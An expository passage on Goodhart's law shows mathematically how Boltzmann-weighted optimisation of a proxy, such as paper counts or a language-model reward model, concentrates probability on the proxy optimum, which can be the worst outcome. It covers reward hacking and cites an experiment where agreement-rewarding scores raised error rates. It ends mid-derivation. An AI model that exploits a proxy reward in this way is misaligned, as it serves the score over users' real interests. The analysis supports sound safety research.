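# How optimising a proxy over a bounded set of outcomes can concentrate probability on the worst one

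## Proxies, feasible sets and Goodhart's law

Proxy optimisation means choosing among possible outcomes by a score that stands in for what people really want. Schools use exam marks this way, and AI developers use learned scores of how good an answer looks. The score is usually informative at first. Following it too closely can cause trouble, because the outcome with the highest score may not be good and is sometimes the worst one available. This general problem is called Goodhart's law. In the extreme case, as the choice follows the score ever more closely, all the probability can concentrate on one outcome.

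### A department that counts its papers

A university department that wants good research might reward its staff for the number of papers they publish, as is common practice. In June 2026 the US National Institutes of Health observed that measures of scientific success rely heavily on publication and citation counts, according to Cambridge University Press's *Supporting reform on research assessment* (2026).

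An *outcome* is one complete result, here everything the department does and publishes in a year. The *feasible set*, S, contains every outcome the department could produce with its staff, money and hours. *True utility*, G, is how good an outcome is by the standard that matters, here the worth of the research. The *proxy*, M, is the score the department optimises instead, here the number of papers.

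Suppose only three outcomes are feasible. The staff can write four thorough papers, eight solid ones, or twenty fragments made by cutting up single studies. The figures are invented, but the EA Forum entry on Goodhart's law also uses cutting up studies as an example.

| Outcome | Papers (M) | Worth of the research (G) | Probability before anyone counts papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four thorough papers | 4 | 6 | 49.5% |
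| Eight solid papers | 8 | 9 | 49.5% |
| Twenty fragments | 20 | 0 | 1% |

The last column is the *reference distribution*, π0, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes before any optimisation. Under π0, paper count and worth have a correlation of about 0.48, because nearly all the probability is on the first two rows, where more papers come with better research. But the pile of fragments is both the *proxy optimum*, the feasible outcome with the highest proxy score, and the *worst point*, the feasible outcome with the lowest true utility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out formally that a positive correlation in a reference distribution does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target.

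*Optimisation pressure*, β, measures how strongly the choice favours high scores. When β is zero, the department carries on as before. If the weight on each outcome grows exponentially with its score, the probability of twenty fragments tends to 1 as β rises without limit.

Real departments feel much weaker pressure than that, and the evidence on how it affects them is mixed. In the mid-1990s Australia began distributing research money to universities under a formula based partly on publication counts, and many universities passed the money on to the departments or individuals who had earned it. Butler (2003), in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, found that output rose dramatically, with the biggest increase in journals at the lower end of the impact scale. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, also reported that the country's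 citation impact had dropped from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. The formula is an unlikely cause of that drop, which came before the first payments. van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with longer time series and found that research quality went up after the funding system came in. Output certainly rose, but it is doubtful that quality fell. This is consistent with the three-row example, where a shift from four thorough papers to eight solid ones is an improvement, and mild pressure may produce little else.

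### Bounded, closed and compact

Whether a proxy optimum exists depends on the shape of the feasible set. If each outcome is described by a list of numbers, such as hours worked and money spent, the set is *bounded* when some fixed ceiling exceeds the size of every number in every feasible outcome. It is *closed* if it contains its own edge, meaning that any outcome that feasible outcomes come arbitrarily close to is also feasible. A budget of at most 10,000 hours gives a closed set, but a budget of strictly less than 10,000 hours does not. When a finite list of numbers can describe every outcome, a set that is both bounded and closed is *compact*. When no finite list is enough, a bounded and closed set may not be compact. In any space with a notion of distance, a set is compact if every infinite sequence of outcomes in it has a subsequence that converges to an outcome in the set.

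A proxy is continuous if small enough changes in the outcome make only small changes in the score. A continuous proxy on a non-empty compact set always has a maximum. To prove this, we take a sequence of feasible outcomes whose scores approach the highest level that feasible scores can approach. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a feasible outcome. By continuity, the score at that outcome equals this level, so no feasible outcome scores higher. If the set is not closed or not bounded, there may be no maximum. For example, suppose the score is the number of hours worked. If the hours must be strictly less than 10,000, there is always a higher feasible score closer to 10,000. If there is no limit on hours, the score can increase indefinitely.

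The argument shows that at least one outcome maximises the proxy, though several may tie. The same argument applied to the negative of true utility shows that a worst outcome exists, provided G is continuous.

Every finite set is compact, and any score on a finite set of separate outcomes is continuous. A language model composes its answers from a fixed set of text fragments, so limiting answer length makes the number of possible answers finite. That number is enormous, but at least one answer still has the highest score.

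A bounded feasible set is easy to confuse with a bounded utility function. The first limits which outcomes the optimiser can reach with its time, money or computing power, while the second limits how good or bad an outcome can be. Either can hold without the other. If the outcomes are the numbers between 0 and 1, excluding 0, and the true utility of x is −1/x, the set is bounded but utility has no lower bound. If x can instead be any non-negative number and its utility is x/(1 + x), the set is unbounded but utility stays between 0 and 1, and there is no best outcome.

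A continuous G has a lowest value on a compact set, so the possible harm is finite, though it may be enormous. Compactness also does not determine whether the proxy optimum is near the worst point.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. That year Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based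 on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities (p. 308, according to *Goodhart’s Law* in FORRT's open scholarship glossary). Strathern was restating a version that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's implies that the thing people wanted gets worse, since a measure can stop being informative while the thing it used to track stays the same or improves.

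Several different mechanisms can break the link. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four of them. They imagine a regulator who cannot act on the goal G directly and therefore admits only those states whose proxy score M reaches some threshold; a higher threshold means more pressure. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, illustrates all four variants with height and skill at basketball. Height is the proxy and skill the goal, except in the causal example, where the two change places:

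- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. A random seven-footer in their twenties is probably not as good as the best player, who is only 6 feet 3.
- Extremal: where the proxy takes extreme values, its old relationship with the goal may no longer hold. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces and would have struggled to play at all.
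- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the one does nothing for the other. Someone who wants to be taller notices the correlation and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: people with other aims learn what the proxy is and exploit it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The regressional variant is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it can be mild. Suppose the proxy is the true utility plus independent noise, and that utility and noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. An outcome with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true utility of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected true utility of 3. Both scores overstate the expected utility, but the outcome with the higher score is still the better choice on average.

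In the extremal variant, the outcome with the higher proxy score can be the worse choice. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. People may fit a simplified proxy to ordinary cases, where the terms they left out are small, and then select outcomes for which those terms are large. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that the problem may not appear under weak optimisation. They suggest that regressional effects appear at the lowest levels of optimisation, followed roughly in order by causal, extremal and adversarial ones.

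The collapse of probability onto a proxy optimum is mainly extremal. A disc makes a good picture of it. Let each outcome be a point on a disc of radius 5 centred on zero, with its proxy score measured across and its true utility measured upwards. For the reference distribution take a two-dimensional bell curve in which both quantities have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and discard whatever falls outside the disc. Outcomes with a proxy score of 3 have an average true utility of about 2.4, so moderate selection works well. But the highest score available is 5, and the only outcome that has it is the rightmost point of the disc, where true utility is 0. That is exactly the average before any optimisation. The correlation in the bulk of the distribution has no bearing on where this point lies, since the edge of the feasible set fixes it alone. (The worst point, at −5,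 is somewhere else entirely, so in this case the limit is mediocre and not disastrous.)

Part of the effect is also regressional. Short of the limit, some of the outcomes that gain probability score highly because of error in the proxy, and their true utility is lower than their scores suggest. The model does not represent causal and adversarial effects separately, because M, G and S stay fixed as the pressure rises. The outcomes themselves can include these effects, however, because each outcome is complete and so covers whatever people do in response to the target. For example, a department in which everyone games the paper count is a point in the feasible set with a high M and a low G.

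### Measuring the shift, and learned proxies

To compare different amounts of optimisation one needs a measure of how far probability has moved. The usual one is the *KL divergence*, named after Kullback and Leibler. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q over a list of outcomes x, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

Suppose we divide the department's outcomes into just two, "twenty fragments" with reference probability 0.01 and "anything else" with 0.99, and pressure brings both to 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), or −0.342 + 1.956, which is about 1.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If all the probability moves to the fragments, the divergence is ln 100, about 4.61 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the distributions in the half-and-half case gives 0.64 instead of 1.61, so the divergence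 is not a distance in the everyday sense. It also doesn't measure damage, since the figures would be the same if the rare outcome were a brilliant year of research.

Much of the experimental work on this subject uses a learned proxy called the *reward model*, usually a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Developers fit it to comparisons in which people, or another AI system, have marked the better of two answers. They then tune a language model by trial and error towards answers with high scores, often with a penalty for KL divergence from the untuned model. The untuned model's answers form the reference distribution, and the quality of the answers is the true utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a survey by Casper and colleagues for one reason that score and quality differ, which is that developers fit the reward model on a narrow range of behaviour.

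For both a department and a language model, where probability goes under unlimited pressure depends on the proxy and on which outcomes the reference distribution allows, not on true utility. The proxy optimum may therefore be the best outcome available, a middling one like the edge of the disc, or the worst. How average true utility changes as pressure increases depends on the whole reference distribution and on how true utility varies with the proxy score. In the three-row example, a little pressure slightly raises the average worth of the research by moving the department from four papers towards eight, but more pressure then drives that average towards zero.

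## Boltzmann weighting and its limit

In the department example, the weight on each outcome grew exponentially with its proxy score. For a list of outcomes x, the probability of x under optimisation pressure β is

π_β(x) = π0(x) exp(β M(x)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σ π0(y) exp(β M(y)).

This is *Boltzmann weighting*, which statisticians call exponential tilting. The formula multiplies each outcome's reference probability by the exponential, then divides by the sum Z(β) so that the new probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 every multiplier is 1, so the new distribution is π0. Physicists use the same formula with energy in place of the negative of the score and β as the inverse of temperature, which is why mathematicians often call the limit of unlimited pressure the zero-temperature limit. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) instead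 uses β for the temperature itself, so a small β there means strong pressure.

Dividing the formula for one outcome by the formula for another removes Z(β):

π_β(x) / π_β(y) = [π0(x) / π0(y)] × exp(β (M(x) − M(y))).

Only differences in score matter, so adding 10 to every score does not change the probabilities. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β cannot be interpreted without knowing the units of the score.

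### Where the exponential comes from

Many other rules would also shift probability towards high scores. The exponential is the solution to one particular trade-off, in which a high mean proxy score is desirable but each nat of KL divergence from the reference distribution costs 1/β. The task is to find the distribution π that maximises

F(π) = E_π[M] − (1/β) D(π‖π0).

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a short proof that π_β is the only solution when the set of outcomes is finite. If π gives any probability to an outcome that has none under π0, the divergence is infinite, so such a π cannot win. For outcomes that do have reference probability, rearranging the weighting formula gives

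M(x) = (1/β) [ln Z(β) + ln(π_β(x)/π0(x))].

Putting this into F makes the terms in π0 cancel, which leaves

F(π) = (1/β) ln Z(β) − (1/β) D(π‖π_β).

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique maximiser.

No distribution within the same KL divergence of π0 has a higher mean proxy score than π_β, because it would then also have a higher F. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces this solution back to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975.

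### How fast the score and the divergence rise

The derivative of ln Z(β) is the mean proxy score under π_β, because differentiating each term of Z(β) multiplies it by M(x). Taking the logarithm of the weighting formula and differentiating then gives

d ln π_β(x) / dβ = M(x) − E_β[M].

So an outcome gains probability as long as its score is above the current mean, and loses probability once the mean has passed it. To find how the mean itself changes, we multiply each outcome's rate of change by its score and add up:

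d E_β[M] / dβ = Σ π_β(x) M(x) (M(x) − E_β[M]) = Var_β(M).

The KL divergence from the reference distribution is β E_β[M] − ln Z(β). Differentiating this gives E_β[M] + β Var_β(M) − E_β[M], and so

d D(π_β‖π0) / dβ = β Var_β(M).

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) both derive these identities, and the second adds the condition that Z(β) is finite for every β. This condition always holds when the score is bounded, as it is for a continuous proxy on a compact set.

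A variance is never negative, so neither the mean score nor the divergence can fall as pressure rises. The ratio of their rates of change shows that the mean score rises by 1/β for each additional nat of divergence. At β = 0.5 that is 2 units of score per nat, and at β = 5 it is 0.2. Most of the gain in the proxy therefore comes early, while the distribution is still close to where it started. Mean true utility can rise or fall, depending on the sign of true utility's covariance with the proxy score.

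### Three outcomes under rising pressure

Suppose there are three outcomes. A has reference probability 0.60, a proxy score of 0 and a true utility of 0. B has reference probability 0.39, and both its score and its utility are 1. C has reference probability 0.01, the highest score, 2, and the lowest utility, −1. The normalising constant is then Z(β) = 0.60 + 0.39 exp(β) + 0.01 exp(2β).

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean proxy score | KL divergence (nats) | Mean true utility |
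|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.235 | 0.686 | 0.079 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.628 | 0.324 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 3.66 | 0.019 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.208 | 0.790 | 1.79 | 3.31 | −0.58 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 2.00 | 4.59 | −0.996 |

The proxy score improves in every row. Someone who saw only that column would have no reason to stop.

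A loses probability from the start because its score is below the mean. B gains probability until the mean score reaches 1, at β of about 2.05, when B has 72% of the probability. After that B loses probability, although it is still the best outcome. Mean true utility starts to fall a little before B's peak, at β of about 1.56, because by then C's growing share lowers it more than B's growing share raises it.

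C overtakes B when 0.01 exp(2β) = 0.39 exp(β), which gives β = ln 39 ≈ 3.66. In general, a higher-scoring outcome overtakes a lower-scoring one when β equals the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities (lower-scoring to higher-scoring), divided by the gap between their scores. Rarity gives only weak protection because this threshold grows with the logarithm of the ratio. If C were a million times rarer, with a reference probability of one in a hundred million, it would still overtake B at β ≈ 17.5.

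Dandapanthula and colleagues worked out a case like this with a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two answers, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate the weighting exactly. The proxy scores came from the same model, prompted separately to reward agreement with the user. Weighting by those scores at β = 4 raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

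### The limit on a finite set

Let M* be the highest score among the outcomes that have some reference probability, and let O be the set of outcomes that reach it. Dividing the top and bottom of the weighting formula by exp(β M*) gives

π_β(x) = π0(x) exp(−β (M* − M(x))) / Σ π0(y) exp(−β (M* − M(y))).

As β grows, the exponential stays at 1 for outcomes in O and tends to 0 for all others, because their exponents tend to −∞. The denominator therefore tends to π0(O), the total reference probability of the proxy optima. The limit is the reference distribution restricted to O and renormalised, so each outcome x in O has probability π0(x)/π0(O) and every other outcome has probability 0. If there is only one optimum, it gets all the probability.

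The probability outside O shrinks exponentially as β grows. If the next-best score is δ below M*, that probability is at most exp(−βδ) × (1 − π0(O))/π0(O). A tiny δ can greatly slow this convergence but cannot prevent it. The KL divergence levels off at −ln π0(O), which is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, in the three-outcome example.

The proof does not use the true utility G. In the limit, mean true utility is the average of G over the proxy optima. In the example, this average is −1 because the proxy optimum, C, also happens to be the worst point.

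*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for an optimiser that makes a sequence of choices, each affecting the situation it faces next. With finitely many situations and actions, the limit is the optimal pattern of behaviour with the smallest divergence from the reference. This is again π0 restricted to the optima when there is only one choice, but it can differ for a sequence, because the divergence includes every step and two equally good first actions may lead to later steps that differ from the reference by different amounts.

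### Continuous sets and Laplace's method

If outcomes vary continuously, as hours of work or sums of money do, a single point usually has no reference probability, and the finite proof no longer applies. A similar proof works if the set of outcomes is compact, M is continuous, one outcome x* has the highest score M*, and every neighbourhood of x* has positive reference probability. For any small margin ε, the outcomes within ε/2 of the top score have some positive reference probability q, so together they contribute at least q exp(β(M* − ε/2)) to Z(β). Outcomes more than ε below the top together contribute at most exp(β(M* − ε)). Their share of the probability is therefore at most exp(−βε/2)/q, which tends to 0 as β grows.

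This puts nearly all the probability on outcomes with nearly optimal scores. Because the feasible set is compact, these outcomes must also be close to x*. The part of the set outside any open neighbourhood of x* is also compact, so the score has a maximum there, and this maximum is below M*. The probability of the neighbourhood therefore tends to 1, however small the neighbourhood is, and the limit is a point mass at x*.

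Laplace's method, a standard way of approximating integrals that contain a large exponential, adds the speed and the shape. With one variable and a smooth peak inside the set, the score near x* is about M* − ½k(x − x*)², where k measures how sharply the peak curves. The weighted probability near x* then looks like a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(βk). Writing p0 for the density of the reference distribution, the area under the curve before rescaling is approximately

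exp(β M*) × p0(x*) × √(2π/(βk)), where π is the ordinary number 3.14….

*Generalized Curie-Weiss Model and Quadratic Pressure in Ergodic Theory* (2016) states this formula and notes that splitting the integral into pieces can handle several maxima. If several smooth peaks have the same height, the exponential and the factor in β cancel, and each peak's share of the limit is proportional to p0(x*)/√k. With more than one variable, the determinant of the negated matrix of second derivatives replaces k. *A variational framework for modal estimation* (2026) and *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) derive these shares for a uniform reference, and the second paper notes that the shares are equal only when all the determinants are equal.

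Among equally high peaks, flatter ones get more probability because more of the outcomes around them score almost as well as the top. If two such peaks have curvatures 1 and 4 and the same reference density, the flatter one gets two-thirds of the probability. If the sharper peak has four times the density, it gets two-thirds instead. In the limit, flatness and density matter only when the peaks are exactly equal in height. Suppose a peak is a hundred times narrower than its rival and higher by 0.1. The wide peak has most of the probability at moderate pressure, but the narrow one overtakes it at β = ln(100)/0.1, about 46, and has all of it in the limit.

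The score may still be increasing at the boundary of the feasible set. If it falls at a steady rate s inwards from the edge, and the reference density at the edge is positive, the distance from the edge follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(βs). The typical distance is therefore of order 1/β, compared with 1/√β at a smooth interior peak. With s = k = 1 and β = 10,000, the typical distance is 0.0001 from the edge and 0.01 from the interior peak. The mean score falls short of its maximum by an amount of order 1/β in both cases, so one could not detect the difference from the proxy score alone.

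The disc described earlier, with the proxy on the horizontal axis and true utility on the vertical axis, shows both rates. Probability concentrates near the right-hand edge at the fast rate. It moves along the edge towards the rightmost point at the slow rate, because the edge there is almost vertical and moving along it barely changes the proxy. The reference distribution also favours points above the rightmost one. Together, these effects keep mean true utility at about 0.5 when β = 100, although its limit is 0.

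A peak can also be flatter than any parabola. If the score falls with the fourth power of distance from the peak, the typical distance is of order β^(−1/4), or about 0.1 at β = 10,000. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (2021) derives convergence rates for such cases. When such a peak ties with an ordinary smooth one, all the probability concentrates on the flatter one as β goes to infinity.

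When the limit is a point with no reference probability, the KL divergence keeps growing as β increases, though very slowly, whereas on a finite set it levels off. At a smooth interior peak, each doubling of β eventually adds about 0.35 nats per dimension.

### When the limit is not a single point

Ties for the highest proxy score are the most common exception to concentration on a single outcome. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model with one good answer and K bad ones, where the proxy gives every bad answer the same inflated score. However rare the bad answers are at first, in the limit they share all the probability equally. Each of them is also a worst outcome, so the tie does not raise true utility. In a continuous set, the tied optima may form a curve or surface. *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures* (2021) describes earlier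 results for this case, in which the limit is a distribution over that curve or surface.

An outcome with zero reference probability stays at zero under any optimisation pressure, because the weighting only multiplies the reference probability. In the three-outcome example, removing C from the reference distribution would send all the probability to B as β grows, and mean true utility would rise to 1 instead of falling to −1. If C's reference probability were instead reduced to one in a trillion, C would still overtake B at a β of about 27. No number of ordinary samples can establish that an outcome is impossible rather than very unlikely.

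The same thing can happen on a continuous set even when the reference distribution covers all of it. Jhaveri and colleagues consider choosing a number between 0 and 1, with a uniform reference distribution and a reward of 1 for exactly one-half and 0 for anything else. The highest reward is 1, but the chance of drawing exactly one-half is zero, so the weighted distribution stays uniform for every β. The relevant maximum is 0, the *essential supremum* of the reward, which is the lowest value that the reward exceeds with probability zero. The example depends on the jump in the reward at one-half. If the reward were continuous, outcomes near the optimum would earn nearly as much, and together they would have positive probability under the reference distribution.

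The score may also have no maximum on the feasible set. In the earlier example, where the score is hours worked and must stay below 10,000, probability concentrates near 10,000 as β grows, but 10,000 itself is not feasible. Adding that point to the set gives the score a maximum. On an unbounded set, the weighted distribution may not exist at all. Suppose outcomes are the non-negative numbers, the reference density is exp(−x) and the score is x. Then Z(β) = 1/(1 − β) for β < 1, but Z(β) is infinite for β ≥ 1, so the weighted density cannot be normalised.

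Some exceptions occur in infinite systems. *On the Zero-Temperature Limit of Gibbs States* (Chazottes and Hochman, 2009) studies endless sequences of zeros and ones. Every position contributes to the score, so the total is usually infinite and the weighting formula cannot be applied directly. The usual substitute is the distribution that maximises the entropy (a measure of variety) per position plus β times the mean score per position.

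The construction starts with a set of permitted sequences and scores every sequence by how close it is to that set. The permitted sequences consist of blocks at ever longer scales. There are two kinds of block, one with more than two-thirds zeros and the other with less than one-third. At odd-numbered scales there are vastly more different blocks of the second kind, and at even-numbered scales vastly more of the first. As β rises, longer blocks start to matter, and the entropy term gives more weight to whichever kind is more numerous at that length. The distribution therefore keeps swinging between mostly zeros and mostly ones, even as its score gets steadily closer to the best possible. If true utility depended on the share of zeros, its mean would not converge either.

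The limit of Boltzmann weighting always exists on a finite set, and Chazottes and Hochman list infinite cases where it also exists, for example when only one distribution achieves the best mean score. They show that in three or more dimensions, convergence can fail even when each position interacts only with others within a fixed distance.

Even when an infinite system has a limit, the rule about flat peaks may fail. In *Selection of measures for a potential with two maxima at the zero temperature limit*, Baraviera, Leplaideur and Lopes (2018) study sequences built from three symbols, where the two optima are all zeros and all ones and the peak at all zeros is flatter. They expected all zeros to get all the probability, but the result depends on the penalty α for the third symbol, which appears in neither optimum. If α is below 1, all zeros does get all the probability. If α is exactly 1,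 it gets about 72%, and if α is above 1, the two optima get equal shares.

### What the weighting is a model of

Boltzmann weighting can describe noisy choice. Suppose someone judges each option's score with a random error and picks whichever looks best. If the options have equal reference probabilities and the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) of scale 1/β, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann. With other kinds of error, the match is usually only approximate. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derive a similar trade-off for a decision-maker with limited resources for working out the best action, and they measure the use of those resources in terms of information. On this reading, the KL term represents the resources used in deliberation, and a high β describes someone who needs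 few resources to deliberate.

The weighting is also the mathematical target when developers train a language model with a KL penalty, and a weaker penalty means a higher β. The target is an idealisation of what training produces, as Dandapanthula and colleagues say of their own theory. Nobody can compute the target directly for long answers, because Z(β) is a sum over every possible answer. With 50,000 possible text fragments, there are about 10^470 answers of just 100 fragments.

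Training instead roughly estimates each step from a handful of sampled answers. *BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculated updates for three models from 16 sampled answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, then checked how well the updates agreed with the exact target. Agreement was about nine times lower on 48 fresh answers to the same problems than on the 16 used to calculate the update. It was still well above chance, so the updates pointed partly towards the target. The extra agreement on the original answers was overfitting, which repeated passes over the same answers can magnify. A trained model may therefore have moved far from the reference while gaining less proxy score than exact weighting would at the same divergence.

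Best-of-n draws n outcomes from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It uses only the ranking of the scores, while Boltzmann weighting also uses the size of the gaps between them. In the three-outcome example, best-of-100 selects C with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and practically never selects A. Boltzmann weighting that gives C the same 63% still leaves A with nearly 1%. Wang and colleagues report that best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution under certain simplifying assumptions but need not do so in general. A softened version, which draws n outcomes and then chooses among them with probabilities proportional to exp(βM), comes closer. Its divergence from the exact weighting shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

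*Introducing Statistical Utility Mechanics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses β more loosely to represent the strength of any optimiser. It gives an AI agent a "power level", defined as the KL divergence between the world with the agent's influence and the world without it. Fixing this divergence instead of β removes the problem of units, because rescaling the agent's utility then doesn't change the result. The post also predicts that harm from AI will grow faster than exponentially around human level. That prediction rests on guesses, not derived from the weighting, about how an agent's power and people's ability to correct it will grow.

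The post models an unbounded world whose states follow a multidimensional bell curve, with the agent's utility rising at a constant rate in one direction. Boltzmann weighting shifts the bell curve in that direction without narrowing it, so probability never collapses onto a point, however large β becomes. Average human utility rises or falls linearly with β, depending on whether the human and AI directions agree. Collapse therefore requires the scores to have an upper bound as well as exponential weighting, and a continuous proxy on a compact set always has one.

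## Why true utility can rise before it falls

In the three-outcome example, mean true utility rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. A single formula shows whether mean true utility is rising or falling at any level of optimisation pressure.

### The covariance identity

Under Boltzmann weighting, ln π_β(x) changes at the rate M(x) − E_β[M], so the probability itself changes at π_β(x) times that rate. Multiplying by true utility and adding up gives

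d E_β[G] / dβ = Σ π_β(x) G(x) (M(x) − E_β[M]) = Cov_β(G, M).

When outcomes with above-average scores tend to have above-average utility, the covariance is positive and mean true utility rises. If they tend to have below-average utility, the covariance is negative and mean true utility falls. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the identity for both true and proxy value.

The subscript β means that the covariance is taken under the current distribution, not the reference distribution. In the three-outcome example, the correlation between score and utility starts at 0.83, reaches zero at β ≈ 1.56 and is −0.81 by β = 3, although no outcome's score or utility has changed. At first the correlation mainly reflects A and B, where the outcome with the higher score also has the higher utility. By β = 3 it mainly reflects B and C, where the outcome with the higher score has the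 lower utility.

There is a companion formula for the total change. If w(x) = exp(β M(x)) / Z(β) is the factor by which weighting multiplies an outcome's probability, then

E_β[G] − E_0[G] = Cov_0(G, w),

as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows. This covariance uses the reference distribution, so in principle one could estimate the effect of any pressure from samples collected before optimisation. In practice w can be enormous for rare outcomes. In the three-outcome example at β = 5, it is about 79 for C, which has a reference probability of 1%. A sample of 50 outcomes has a 61% chance of missing C altogether. Someone reweighting such a sample would typically estimate a mean true utility of about 0.99, when the real figure is −0.58.

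A widening gap between the proxy score and true utility is a poor warning sign. The mean gap changes at the rate Var_β(M) − Cov_β(G, M), which can be positive while true utility is still improving. In the three-outcome example, the gap widens from the start, well before true utility peaks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore distinguishes the gap an optimiser encounters from the largest fall in true reward along its path, and notes that the gap also depends on the proxy's units.

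### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that would limit mean true utility to a single turning point. Write θ for the pressure, x for the proxy score and p_θ(x) for the probability or density of x, with the same possible scores at every θ. The hypotheses are:

- For any θ1 < θ2 and x1 < x2, p_θ1(x1) p_θ2(x2) > p_θ1(x2) p_θ2(x1). More pressure therefore always favours the higher of two scores.
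- The derivative of ln p_θ(x) with respect to θ exists, is continuous in x, and strictly increases with x for each fixed θ.
- True utility is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere.

According to the theorem, mean true utility either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one interior turning point. The hypotheses don't restrict how true utility varies with the proxy score. Khalaf and colleagues apply the theorem to best-of-n and to a class of distributions that includes Boltzmann weighting.

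Four proxy scores, k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, are enough to test this. Let the reference probabilities be proportional to exp(−4k²) and the true utilities be 0, 1, −1 and 2, respectively.

| β | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Mean true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 | under 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 16 | under 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 | −0.91 |
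| 24 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 1.95 |

All the theorem's hypotheses hold. The ratio of the probabilities at two pressures is a constant times exp((θ2 − θ1)k), and the derivative of the log-probability is k minus the mean score, so both increase with k. Adding 1 to every utility makes them all non-negative without moving any turning point. But mean true utility peaks at β ≈ 7.6, reaches a trough at β ≈ 15.8 and then rises towards 2, so the theorem is false as stated.

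The second, third and fourth score levels become more probable than the level below them at β = 4, 12 and 20 respectively. Away from these values, a single level has most of the probability, so mean true utility roughly follows the sequence 0, 1, −1, 2 as β increases. Adding more levels with alternating utilities could produce any number of turns. Under best-of-n, mean true utility also changes direction twice on these four levels, but only at impractically large sample sizes. It is about 1 at n = 10,000, −1 at a billion and 2 at 10^17.

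The proof misapplies a theorem of Samuel Karlin. Khalaf and colleagues write the rate of change as the mean of a product, true utility times the derivative of ln p_θ(x). For any fixed θ, this product changes sign at most once as x increases, from negative to positive. They then apply Karlin's theorem that averaging a function over such a family of distributions cannot add sign changes as θ varies. But the theorem requires a fixed function, and this product changes with θ. Karlin's theorem also preserves the order of the signs, so the rate of change could only go from negative to positive. The step would therefore wrongly rule out true utility rising and then falling.

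Khalaf and colleagues also sort the curves into four shapes, according to whether true utility rises or falls with the proxy score at the bottom and top of the range. In the four-level case it rises at both ends, which would imply steady improvement. In slides for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, they repeat the single-turn claim for any method that favours higher scores as pressure rises, again with no condition on true utility.

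The missing condition concerns the average true utility of outcomes with a given proxy score. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) rank outcomes by proxy score and plot average true utility against rank. They prove that, as n grows, mean true utility under best-of-n has no more turning points than this curve. If the curve has a single peak, mean true utility therefore has at most one peak.

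The same condition works for Boltzmann weighting. Let p0(m) be the total reference probability of the outcomes with score m, and g(m) their average true utility. Outcomes with equal scores get equal multipliers, so g does not change with β. Now suppose g rises and then falls, but mean true utility somehow dips, going from above some level c to below it and back above. The sum

Σ p0(m) (g(m) − c) exp(βm)

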